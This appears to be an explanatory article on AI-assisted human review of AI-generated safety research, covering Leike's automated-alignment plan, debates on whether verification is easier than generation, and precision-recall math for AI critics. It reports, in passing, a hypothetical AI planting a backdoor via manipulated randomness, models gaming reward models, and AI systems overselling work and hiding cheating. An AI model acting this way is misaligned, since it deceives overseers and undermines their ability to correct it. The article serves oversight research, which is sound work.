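# AI-Assisted Human Review of AI-Generated Research

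## Why unaided reviewers cannot check all AI research

AI-assisted review of AI-generated research uses AI systems to help people judge research produced by other AI systems or by copies of the same one. The assisting system may point out flaws, argue for or against a conclusion, summarise a long record or run a test, but a person gives the verdict. People need this help because AI systems now carry out much of the research on AI, including research into whether new AI systems are safe, and the people who must approve it often lack the time or knowledge to check it alone.

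### What AI systems hand over, and to whom

A system that does research is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, set up as an agent that can run code, read files and choose its next step. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found agents working on every stage of research, from ideas and literature reviews through code, experiments and analysis to writing and reviewing manuscripts. Any of this work that a system submits for judgement is called a research output. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to repeat a run. A reviewer may therefore have a paper and its code but little to check them against. The survey covers only public systems, and large laboratories may well keep fuller records internally.

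AI already writes 75% or more of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own figures, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic later said that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. That figure appears in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, though. For research and development as a whole, Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves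 the outputs.

Different people approve work at different levels. An engineer decides whether a change goes into the codebase. A senior researcher decides which experiment gets computing time and which result to believe, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) lists this sort of judgement as something people still do better than Claude, "for now". Above them, the company decides whether to release a new model based on an overall safety assessment, which uses many research outputs to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous. If an engineer wrongly approves a change, someone can usually fix the bug later, but a company that wrongly approves a dangerous model may be unable to correct its mistake.

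### Too much, too difficult, or systematically misjudged

A reviewer can be unable to check a piece of research because there is too much of it, because it is too difficult, or because people systematically misjudge it. Discussions of oversight often treat these as one problem, but a solution to one may not help with another.

The most visible obstacle is the quantity of work to review. 金融界 reported that in the third quarter of 2026 the average Anthropic engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic had warned in June that such counts measure quantity over quality and overstate the gain in productivity. Bodkin and colleagues studied how review changes as code output grows, using pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor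 nearly tripled the amount of code submitted. Over the same period, the number of comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level where the code showed traces of AI use, and to 46% where it did not. Yet the share of pull requests without such traces that got some human review stayed at about 80%. These figures suggest that reviewers checked each line less closely, but they do not establish it, because fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and a reviewer can read closely without commenting. In principle, more reviewers or more hours would solve this problem.

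More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge needed to judge the work. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, researches alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He gave a hypothetical example in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), in which a malicious AI system writes training code that secretly manipulates the source of randomness. Training a model depends on random numbers, and whoever controls them can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that somebody can exploit later. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss the flaw however long they spend on the code, while one who has heard of it at least knows where to look. A reviewer with the right expertise can therefore help in this case, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect that such expertise may not always exist. In *Automated Alignment is Harder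 Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, they write that future safety research could rest on concepts so foreign to human thinking that no expert can follow the argument.

The same paper's example of systematic error is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. The belief was widespread and reasonable, since every other wave they knew of needed a medium, but it was wrong. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have approved a paper that assumed the aether, and a larger panel would have approved it with more confidence. Bowkis and colleagues use "hard to supervise" for tasks like this, where human judgement leans consistently towards the wrong answer. Uncertainty alone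 is much less of a problem, because uncertain reviewers err in both directions and know to ask for more evidence.

Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety researchers can count on the same correction. If an overall safety assessment is too optimistic, the researchers may find out only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

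### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How confident a reviewer can be of a verdict depends heavily on the type of task. In November 2024, Leike distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and other researchers have since taken up the distinction. In Bowkis and colleagues' version, a crisp task has clear criteria for success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. Proving a theorem is crisp, and so is writing the code for a specified experiment. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. Most tasks lie somewhere between the two. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that a reviewer of a fuzzy task must make a yes-or-no decision for which a correct answer exists but usually cannot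 be known.

A task can be fuzzy, meaning that nobody can write down exactly what counts as a correct answer, and still be easy to supervise. Nobody can define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, for example, but people recognise buses easily, so their judgements are a good standard. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research has an unusual amount of work that is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. A team that wants to make a model more capable can run it on a benchmark, look at the score and try again, but a team that wants to know whether a model would do serious harm cannot give it the opportunity and watch. The safety team has to rely on stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the risk of serious harm.

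Crisp tasks also involve fuzzy decisions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes the code for a safety test, a seemingly crisp task, but names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. The code runs and passes every check, but the experiment is worthless. A reviewer used to human colleagues, who would seldom make this mistake, may not think to look at the file name.

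### How a judge's mistakes become a model's habits

Developers also use human judgements to train models, which makes bad judgements more harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people compare answers from a model and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and use its scores to adjust the first model towards answers that score well. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* counts about 50,000 human comparisons and some 300,000 training episodes for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. With this many comparisons, one judge's careless slip usually has little effect, but the reward model learns mistakes that judges make regularly, and training then reinforces them. If judges prefer a report that sounds complete to one that admits a failed experiment, the model learns to sound complete.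 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose remarks Willison (2024) reposted, called the reward model "just a vibe check" and added that a model in training quickly learns to game it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on tasks that are large or hard to check by program. This does not prove that flawed judgements caused the behaviour, but it is what one would expect if they had. Such training also affects later review, because the errors that remain are disproportionately those that human judges tend to overlook.

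In a 2023 interview, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that human feedback will not scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. Methods meant to extend supervision past that point are called scalable oversight, which Leike defined as a set of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. Bodkin and colleagues quote two other definitions. One, from 2016, is about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, so its concern is quantity. The other, from 2022, is about the difficulty of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Neither mentions judges who are confidently wrong, so a method could do well by both definitions without reducing that problem.

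### Leike's plan

In March 2022, Leike proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a research strategy centred on evaluation. In software, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. People would build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, instead of looking for a complete solution to the alignment problem. The system would generate most of the work, and people would concentrate on evaluating its output. They would use the work that passed to align a more capable successor, then repeat the process with the successor doing the research. Researchers have since built early versions of these automated alignment researchers.

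Part of the plan's appeal is that the system has to meet few requirements. Leike argued later that year in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that it need not be fully aligned, because people should distrust its work anyway and discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate. It also does not need internet access, persistent memory or much knowledge of biology and physics. But the research it produces needs closer scrutiny, because that research would shape the next generation of AI and so, Leike noted, gives an AI system a way to seek power over people.

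In the interview with Filan, Leike spoke of automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research to multiply its output a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and conceded that people could not look at all of it and would miss important bugs. The plan depends on research being easier to evaluate than to produce, which Leike believes and others dispute. In a forum thread on the original proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter thought the main problem was the incentives created by optimising for whatever looks promising to a human reviewer.

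In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike was more optimistic than ever, and his plan had changed little in nearly four years. The aim is now a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Claude was already writing almost all of the research code, and Leike expected that researchers would be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher because alignment is their own field. He calls the problem unsolved beyond that level. Once people no longer understand what models do, improving them would be like chasing a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

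The scalable oversight researchers at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, but Leike says they made little progress and do not really know why. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers do not benefit from reasoning, so techniques built on reasoning cannot improve the results. If he is right, the results reflect the available test questions more than the techniques, and better test questions are hard to find because the correct answers to fuzzy tasks are hard to establish.

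Leike does not think this has to stop the plan. Several areas of alignment research now have usable measures of progress. Research taste, the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing, might become a bottleneck, but models could make up for poor taste by trying many things, filtering for interesting findings and repeatedly replicating the best ones. Replication protects well against lucky results but much less against a mistaken assumption that every repetition shares. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be more common in AI-generated research than in human research because the agents have the same weights and training data.

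### Precision and recall

Reviewers who discard whatever they cannot evaluate keep out bad work but also lose some good work. Precision and recall measure these two effects. For example, someone gathers 20 mushrooms, 18 of them edible, in a wood where 60 edible mushrooms were growing. Precision is the share of the gathered mushrooms that are edible, here 90%. Recall is the share of the 60 edible mushrooms that were gathered, here 30%. A more cautious gatherer who leaves every doubtful mushroom behind will usually have higher precision and lower recall.

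For a reviewer of research proposals, acceptance precision is the share of accepted proposals that are sound, and acceptance recall is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer accepted. For an AI system that looks for flaws, precision is the share of its complaints that are justified, and recall is the share of real flaws that it finds. Recall is generally harder to measure. An expert can establish precision by checking the accepted proposals or the complaints, but to establish recall, someone must also look for the sound proposals that the reviewer rejected or the flaws that the system missed.

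## Is research easier to check than to produce?

Leike's plan assumes that research is easier to check than to produce. He argued for this in December 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, mostly with examples from outside AI.

### Leike's examples

The clearest examples are formal problems. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that solving a sudoku means trying many numbers against the rules, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Computer scientists call the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes NP, and the class of those it can also solve quickly P. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Leike wrote that most computer scientists believed the two classes differ. If they do, it is a mathematical fact that checking is easier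 than solving for a large class of problems.

His other examples are everyday ones. A sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can tell who is ahead and playing well is so hard that the best players stand out. Someone who could not build a phone can still tell which of two models is nicer to hold. A company cannot spend as many hours assessing an employee as the employee spends working, so its promotions and dismissals would be close to random if short assessments were uninformative.

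Some of these examples are weaker evidence than others. The one about jobs shows at most that assessments beat chance. Leike also gave a counterexample. People who buy nutritional supplements can't tell without laboratory equipment whether a capsule contains what the label promises, and the market fills up with useless or contaminated products. The safety of an AI model is arguably more like the quality of a supplement than that of a phone, since someone can use a model for months without running into its worst behaviour.

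Among Leike's examples, academic papers most resemble AI-generated research. He conceded that funders have few ways to tell good research from bad and that researchers chase citation counts. But reviewers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, spend roughly a hundredth as much time on a paper as its authors do, and they still agree with one another more often than they would by chance. Leike sensibly limited his claim to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. Reviewers can agree because they share a standard that is wrong, just as physicists in 1880 would have agreed that the aether existed.

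### Exceptions

Leike also listed exceptions. It is easy to write your own signature, but a stranger will struggle to tell whether a signature is yours. It is also easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to decide whether a string of bits is an encrypted picture of a dog. When Leike brought up signatures in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can check one but only someone with the secret key can produce it. Leike thought the real question was whether the principle fails for the tasks that people care about.

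*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a forum post, adds an exception from computer science to the claim that checking is easier than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. It suggests that people get their intuition from NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The formal argument from NP therefore supports the general claim much less than it appears to.

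One commenter replied that a client does not have to deal with arbitrary programs. If a programmer delivers something that might not stop, the client can send it back and ask for a version that obviously stops. Leike's rule of discarding whatever reviewers cannot evaluate works the same way. But the reviewer has to notice that the case is doubtful, and an author who wants to deceive will deliver something that looks simple.

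Leike accepted that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. Programs that play Go better than any person still lose to simple tricks designed against them, so excellent judgement in normal play doesn't guarantee good judgement against an opponent looking for weaknesses.

Leike was also unsure how much easier checking remains when reviewers cannot test things in the real world. Wei's example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write and a user moments to try out, depends on being able to use the site. If a reviewer suspects that code is malicious, running it may be unsafe. Leike thought that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. This seems plausible, because programmers who write their own code can use methods they understand, while a reviewer has to follow the author's choices. He also cited Rice's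 theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. However, the theorem only rules out a method that works on all programs, and a reviewer usually has only one to check.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Earlier in 2022, in the forum thread about his original proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike distinguished two claims that people often conflate. The strong claim is that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least will not accept any bad ones. If so, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback should be enough to train an automated alignment researcher. Leike thought this claim was unlikely to be true, but he did not rule it out for the first systems that could do useful alignment research.

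The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. Leike was "pretty optimistic" that AI-assisted supervision would work even for superhuman alignment research.

The weak claim alone isn't enough for a company deciding whether to act on a proposal, because its reviewers could be much better at evaluating proposals than at writing them and still approve a dangerous one. Some of the disagreement about Leike's plan may come from this gap between "easier" and "easy". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, tried to explain his differences with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wentworth's best guess was that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, which is a stronger claim than saying it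 is easier than finding them.

The main reason to expect AI assistance to help is that people can often recognise a flaw they would never have found. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* agreed that checking whether arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, but said that a correctly identified security hole is usually easy to confirm. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

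Another participant in that discussion asked how this helps, since people could keep fixing the problems an AI system reports without ever learning that the code does exactly what they want. When the reports stop, either no flaws are left or the system has stopped finding them. The objection seems right if the aim is a guarantee. A critic that finds most serious flaws would still lower the risk, and researchers can measure how many it finds.

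People also disagreed about what the lack of counterexamples proves. If some flaws are so subtle that people cannot recognise them even after an explanation, people would mostly not know about them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist. The reply was to look at areas where people eventually find out who was right. If Alice reports a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it exists by breaking into the system. Safety researchers often cannot settle a dispute about serious harm this way.

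Leike discussed a case where even the weak claim fails. Suppose an AI system designs a drug using detailed predictions of biological processes that it cannot explain. An equally capable assistant could not explain them either. Human trials would catch quick side effects but miss very slow ones, so people with AI assistance would be no better at evaluating the drug than the system was at designing it. For the similar case of code that relies on an unexplained intuition, Leike proposed rejecting the code whether or not it would have worked. People would then have to do such tasks themselves or accept a worse solution. He expected alignment research to be able to tolerate even a large loss of this kind.

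The weak claim may also hold only for reviewers with enough expertise. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a giant team of average online gig workers trying to judge a new piece of string theory. Splitting up the task and listening to AI systems debate it probably would not help them much, and professional string theorists might have the same trouble with superhuman string theory. But Carlsmith was asking about research at the level of the best human experts, which he thought was substantially easier to oversee.

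### The dispute over cryptography

Some participants in the 2022 thread worried more about accepting bad proposals than about missing good ones. One commenter thought that people are by default too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the histories of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. Formalising an argument did not seem to help much, because somebody still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match what people care about. Reviewers could learn to distrust a good first impression and search for counterarguments, then for flaws in those counterarguments, but the commenter asked how they would know when to stop searching and run the system.

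The replier said there is "basically no question" that recognising a good cryptosystem (a scheme for protecting messages or data) is easier than designing one. They also said that recognising an attack is easier than inventing it, even when the attack exploits something the formal model left out. They accepted that people often make mistakes, but thought that many of the famous ones in cryptography involved fairly obvious gaps, and that with cheap AI labour somebody would have looked for something better.

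The first commenter replied with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Before anyone could design it, cryptographers had to learn which attacks a good cipher must withstand. The commenter guessed that designing AES took perhaps 10% of the effort of acquiring that knowledge. Cryptographers still did not know how to prove AES secure. If they learned to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

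I think the replier had in mind the effort of judging one design, while the commenter also included the effort of learning how to judge designs at all. In a mature field, earlier generations have already done most of the work of learning how to judge. AI safety is young, so its reviewers may have to do much of that work themselves. The commenter also thought that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy is the better analogy.

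In 2026, an AI system at Anthropic found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. According to *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very likely will not, and the AI system apparently needed no detailed human guidance. Human reviewers had therefore let a seriously flawed scheme advance a long way towards becoming a standard, as the sceptic would expect. But once the attack was found, people could understand it well enough to change their minds about HAWK, which fits the weak claim.

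The time available for review also matters. In the 2022 thread, Christiano said that fooling a reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short. He expected doing good work to quickly become easier in a long evaluation where equally well-informed critics point out holes, though this depends on the kind of work. Wentworth was not persuaded and argued that only a tiny fraction of the proposals that look good to a reviewer would be sound.

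### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith's essay sorts research by how people evaluate it, which helps show where checking is likely to be easier. In what he calls "number go up" research, people mainly check whether a measurement improved. This includes much of the work on making AI more capable and some safety work, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks. Anyone with the computing power can repeat the measurement, but it can still mislead. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against bad intentions in a model's written reasoning hid the cheating without removing it.

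Normal science, as in physics or biology, involves fuzzier questions. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. People have a fairly good record of answering these questions, which Carlsmith attributes to repeated contact with experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. Fields with less of either tend to have a harder time, such as economics, where researchers often cannot run controlled experiments. Much alignment research is normal science in this sense, with the advantage that researchers can look inside an AI model and run new experiments on it at computer speed.

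Conceptual research addresses questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle in time, so people have to think and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. He thinks people's record of judging conceptual research looks fairly weak, because disagreements persist for so long. But he sees some hope in philosophy, where experts often agree on what counts as good work or a forceful objection even when they disagree about the answer.

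In the 2022 thread, Wentworth argued that checking is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because these fields have robust formulations of their main concepts, which alignment research does not yet have. Christiano replied that recognising a robust formulation is also much easier than coming up with one. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its strands. His reply fits the history of physics well, but physicists had experiments to help them recognise the right formulation, and conceptual research has no experiments to rely on.

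An overall safety assessment is partly conceptual even when all the research behind it is empirical, because somebody has to judge how the evidence fits together. Bowkis and colleagues warn that correct research can still produce an overconfident assessment if people combine the results badly. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a first automated alignment researcher will not require major conceptual advances that cannot be checked. He expects reaching safe superintelligence to require them, but hopes that automated empirical research will have produced better ways to evaluate them by then.

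### Would human researchers be stuck too?

Leike also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too. Someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else that the solution worked, so every AI developer would have to solve the problem for itself. Anyone who thinks that human researchers can make progress together therefore seems committed to thinking that they can evaluate research.

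When the same argument came up in the 2022 thread, one commenter answered that human proposals "might contain honest mistakes" but are unlikely to have been selected for looking secure without being secure. Reviewers rely on the author's good faith even if they never think about it. Another participant suggested that people may be better at judging proposals from humans trying to solve the problem than from a somewhat superhuman model optimizing for the highest score, and the reply was "yeah that's a fair point".

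Carlsmith explains why good faith matters by distinguishing between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi both because it is detailed and consistent and because Bob would have struggled to invent such an alibi. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review may catch accidental bugs but miss deliberate ones, and still be good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the programmer. The success of human research shows that people can evaluate work when they have evidence about both the output and the process. With AI systems, evidence about the process may be harder to get.

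Wentworth thought that human authors have a further advantage because they can observe their own thinking and explain it to others. For a person, faking a whole train of thought is harder than faking a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that faking a convincing human-style explanation is easier for it than actually reasoning that way. Christiano suggested imagining that the research is delegated to sociopathic humans, which removes good faith but leaves human abilities unchanged.

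Training an AI on human approval favours the mistakes that reviewers overlook, so the comparison with human researchers can fail even if the AI is not dishonest. One commenter in the 2022 thread proposed avoiding this by training a system to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for approval. Reviewers would then face roughly the same problem they have with human work. Carlsmith considers whether this would work an open question, and alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from.

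Leike's argument is a good answer to anyone who says alignment research is impossible to evaluate but trusts human researchers to solve alignment. It is weaker against someone who doubts that human researchers are doing well. Carlsmith observes that human researchers still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

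## Precision and recall in accepting proposals

Leike's rule of discarding whatever reviewers cannot evaluate will reject some good proposals. He accepted this in the thread on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, writing that precision matters much more than recall because "you can compensate bad recall with compute". An AI system can use more compute to write another proposal when a strict reviewer turns down a good one, but if a lenient reviewer accepts a bad one, people may act on it and do harm that no later proposal can undo.

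### How likely an accepted proposal is to be sound

Acceptance precision depends on acceptance recall, r, and two other numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all submitted proposals that are sound, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of unsound proposals that the reviewer accepts. Out of N proposals, b·N are sound, and the reviewer accepts b·r·N of them. The other (1 − b)·N are unsound, and the reviewer accepts (1 − b)·f·N of those. Dividing the sound acceptances by all acceptances gives

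precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

N cancels out, so generating more proposals of the same quality does not change precision. It is often easier to work with odds, meaning the number of sound proposals for each unsound one:

odds after acceptance = b/(1 − b) × r/f

The first factor is the odds that a proposal is sound before anyone reviews it, and r/f measures how well the reviewer tells sound proposals from unsound ones. A reviewer who accepts both at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged.

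This is Bayes' theorem, which doctors use to interpret diagnostic tests. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied it to scientific papers and concluded that, for most study designs and settings, a research claim is more likely to be false than true. One reason is that scientists in many fields test far more relationships than exist. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* recounts that critics objected to the pessimistic base rates Ioannidis assumed. Applying the formula to AI-generated proposals presents the same difficulty, because the base rate is usually a guess.

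### A worked example

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are sound, and a reviewer accepts 60% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. On average, the reviewer accepts 30 sound proposals and 47.5 unsound ones, so precision is only 39%. The reviewer is twelve times as likely to accept a sound proposal as an unsound one, but this only raises the odds that a proposal is sound from 1:19 before review to 12:19 after acceptance.

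Now the reviewer gets a critic, an AI model that points out flaws. The critic catches the fatal flaw in 90% of the unsound proposals the reviewer would have accepted, but its false objections lead the reviewer to reject half of the sound ones. This lowers r to 30% and f to 0.5%, and raises precision to 76%.

| Review | Proposals | Sound, accepted | Unsound, accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
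| Reviewer alone | 1,000 | 30 | 47.5 | 39% |
| Reviewer alone | 2,000 | 60 | 95 | 39% |
| Reviewer with critic | 1,000 | 15 | 4.75 | 76% |
| Reviewer with critic | 2,000 | 30 | 9.5 | 76% |

Doubling the number of proposals makes up for the 15 sound ones lost by using the critic. The laboratory ends up with as many sound proposals as it had without the critic and a fifth as many unsound ones. Without the critic, generating more proposals would not have raised precision above 39%.

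*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same limit for AI systems that write many answers to a question and submit one that a checker accepts. The chance of submitting a correct answer rises with the number of attempts, but only up to the checker's precision. Other ways of choosing an answer also stop improving. On one set of mathematics problems, a small model given enough attempts found at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

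Whether 76% precision is good enough depends on how much harm an unsound proposal does. If the laboratory gains one unit of value from each sound proposal it accepts, it benefits overall only if it loses less than about 0.6 units from each unsound one without the critic, or about 3.2 with it. These limits equal the odds that an accepted proposal is sound. If the loss is greater, the laboratory would do better to accept nothing.

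Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this with computer programs. They had language models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and kept the first one that passed the standard tests. They then checked whether it was correct with more thorough tests. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong one lost between zero and eight. Even ignoring the cost of computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models, it could be zero when a wrong program lost more points than a correct one earned.

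Extra attempts could lower precision in that experiment, but not in the worked example. The example adds fresh proposals from the same mix, while Stroebl and colleagues' models retried each task until a program passed. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and correct programs for them are rare, so the base rate falls as attempts continue. A laboratory that keeps asking for solutions to the same unsolved safety problem is closer to the experiment than to the example.

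Precision also has to be much higher if people intend to build on many accepted proposals at once. If a safety method relies on 20 of them and each has an independent 76% chance of being sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.4%. To raise that to 90%, each would need a 99.5% chance. With the base rate and recall from the example, the reviewer and critic could then accept only about one in every 12,000 unsound proposals.

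### Why the critic must find most of the flaws

The critic in the example would be annoying to work with, since about a quarter of its objections are wrong. A more careful critic might get only 2% of the sound proposals rejected and catch 40% of the fatal flaws. About 97% of its objections would be justified, and reviewers would probably like it better, but acceptance precision would be only 51%.

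If c is the critic's flaw recall, meaning the share of unsound proposals whose fatal flaw it catches, and w is the share of sound proposals rejected because of its false objections, the critic multiplies r/f by (1 − w)/(1 − c). That is a factor of 5 for the tiresome critic and 1.6 for the careful one. Raising the first critic's flaw recall from 90% to 99% would improve the odds that an accepted proposal is sound tenfold, while eliminating its false objections would only double them. High acceptance precision therefore requires high flaw recall, and tuning a critic to make few but reliable comments may lower acceptance precision. Such tuning can still be right for a tool that people are free to ignore, and OpenAI chose it for its deployed code reviewer (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*).

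The two kinds of error also differ in how easily people can correct them. A reviewer will reject a sound proposal over a false objection only if they believe the objection, and with enough time they can check and overrule it. When the AI misses a flaw, the reviewer has no objection to check. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, calls missed flaws the more dangerous error for a verifier. For example, a flawed lemma would go undetected if both the proposing and the checking model accepted it.

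Shared blind spots also limit what a second critic can add. If a second critic, as good as the first, made its mistakes independently, precision would rise from 76% to 94%. If it missed exactly the same flaws and still rejected half of the remaining sound proposals, precision would fall to 61%. Real AI judges share blind spots. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Iyengar also worked out that a majority vote among repeated judgements lowers precision when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A laboratory would therefore have to test its critics together before assuming that more of them will help.

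### When sound proposals are very rare

If only 5 in 1,000 proposals are sound instead of 50, the same reviewer and critic reach a precision of just 23%. Solving the formula for f gives the highest false acceptance rate that still allows a given precision, P:

f = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P

To reach 90% precision at 30% recall, the reviewer can accept at most about 18 in 10,000 unsound proposals if 5% of all proposals are sound, but fewer than 2 in 10,000 if only 0.5% are sound.

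*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that a verifier accepts and retrains on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer, and a false acceptance rate that used to be harmless lets in more errors than discoveries. The paper calls this the contamination trap. Retraining can make it worse, because the system may repeat accepted errors it has learned from.

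A low success rate is tolerable if the checker never accepts a wrong solution (f = 0), because the base rate then affects only the cost of each correct one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and formally verified every solution. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000. Leike's remark about compute applies best in cases like this. No comparable checker exists for judging whether an experiment supports a safety claim.

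Extra compute also recovers lost proposals only if the reviewer rejects sound ones more or less at random. If the reviewer always rejects proposals that rest on an unfamiliar idea, generating more of them won't help. Avestimehr and colleagues' proof that their system eventually finds every valid discovery assumes that each one has some minimum chance of acceptance. When sound proposals are rare, it may well be because they're unusual, and a strict reviewer could then reject the only good idea every time it comes up.

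Even with a reviewer who is fair to every kind of proposal, each additional discovery takes more generation because the system repeats results it has already found. In *NOVA*, the amount of generation needed for D distinct discoveries grows as D to the power α, where α is greater than 1 and describes how strongly the system favours the results it finds most easily. If α is 2, doubling the number of distinct discoveries takes four times as much generation. This assumes a particular mathematical pattern in how often each result turns up, so α could be quite different for real research.

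### When review time is the bottleneck

Leike treats compute as cheap, but someone also has to read the extra proposals. A reviewer reads on average 1/(b·r) proposals for each sound one accepted. In the example, that is 33 without the critic and 67 with it, if a person reads all of them. If expert hours are scarcer than computing time, raising recall becomes worthwhile, because an expert who wrongly rejects a sound proposal has wasted the time spent reading it.

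One remedy is to let the critic screen proposals before the reviewer sees them. If its error rates are the same across all 2,000 proposals, it passes 240, and the reviewer accepts the same ones as before while reading far fewer than the original 1,000. But the reviewer never sees the proposals the critic rejects, so nobody overrules its false objections.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried such screening in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* because they could not have read everything themselves. They ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and its built-in verifier cut the responses to 212 candidates. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas quickly reduced these to 27, accepting that their judgements might be noisier, and specialists then examined those 27. Of the 200 candidates the team could grade definitively,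 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The verifier's precision therefore varies almost fivefold depending on which standard is used.

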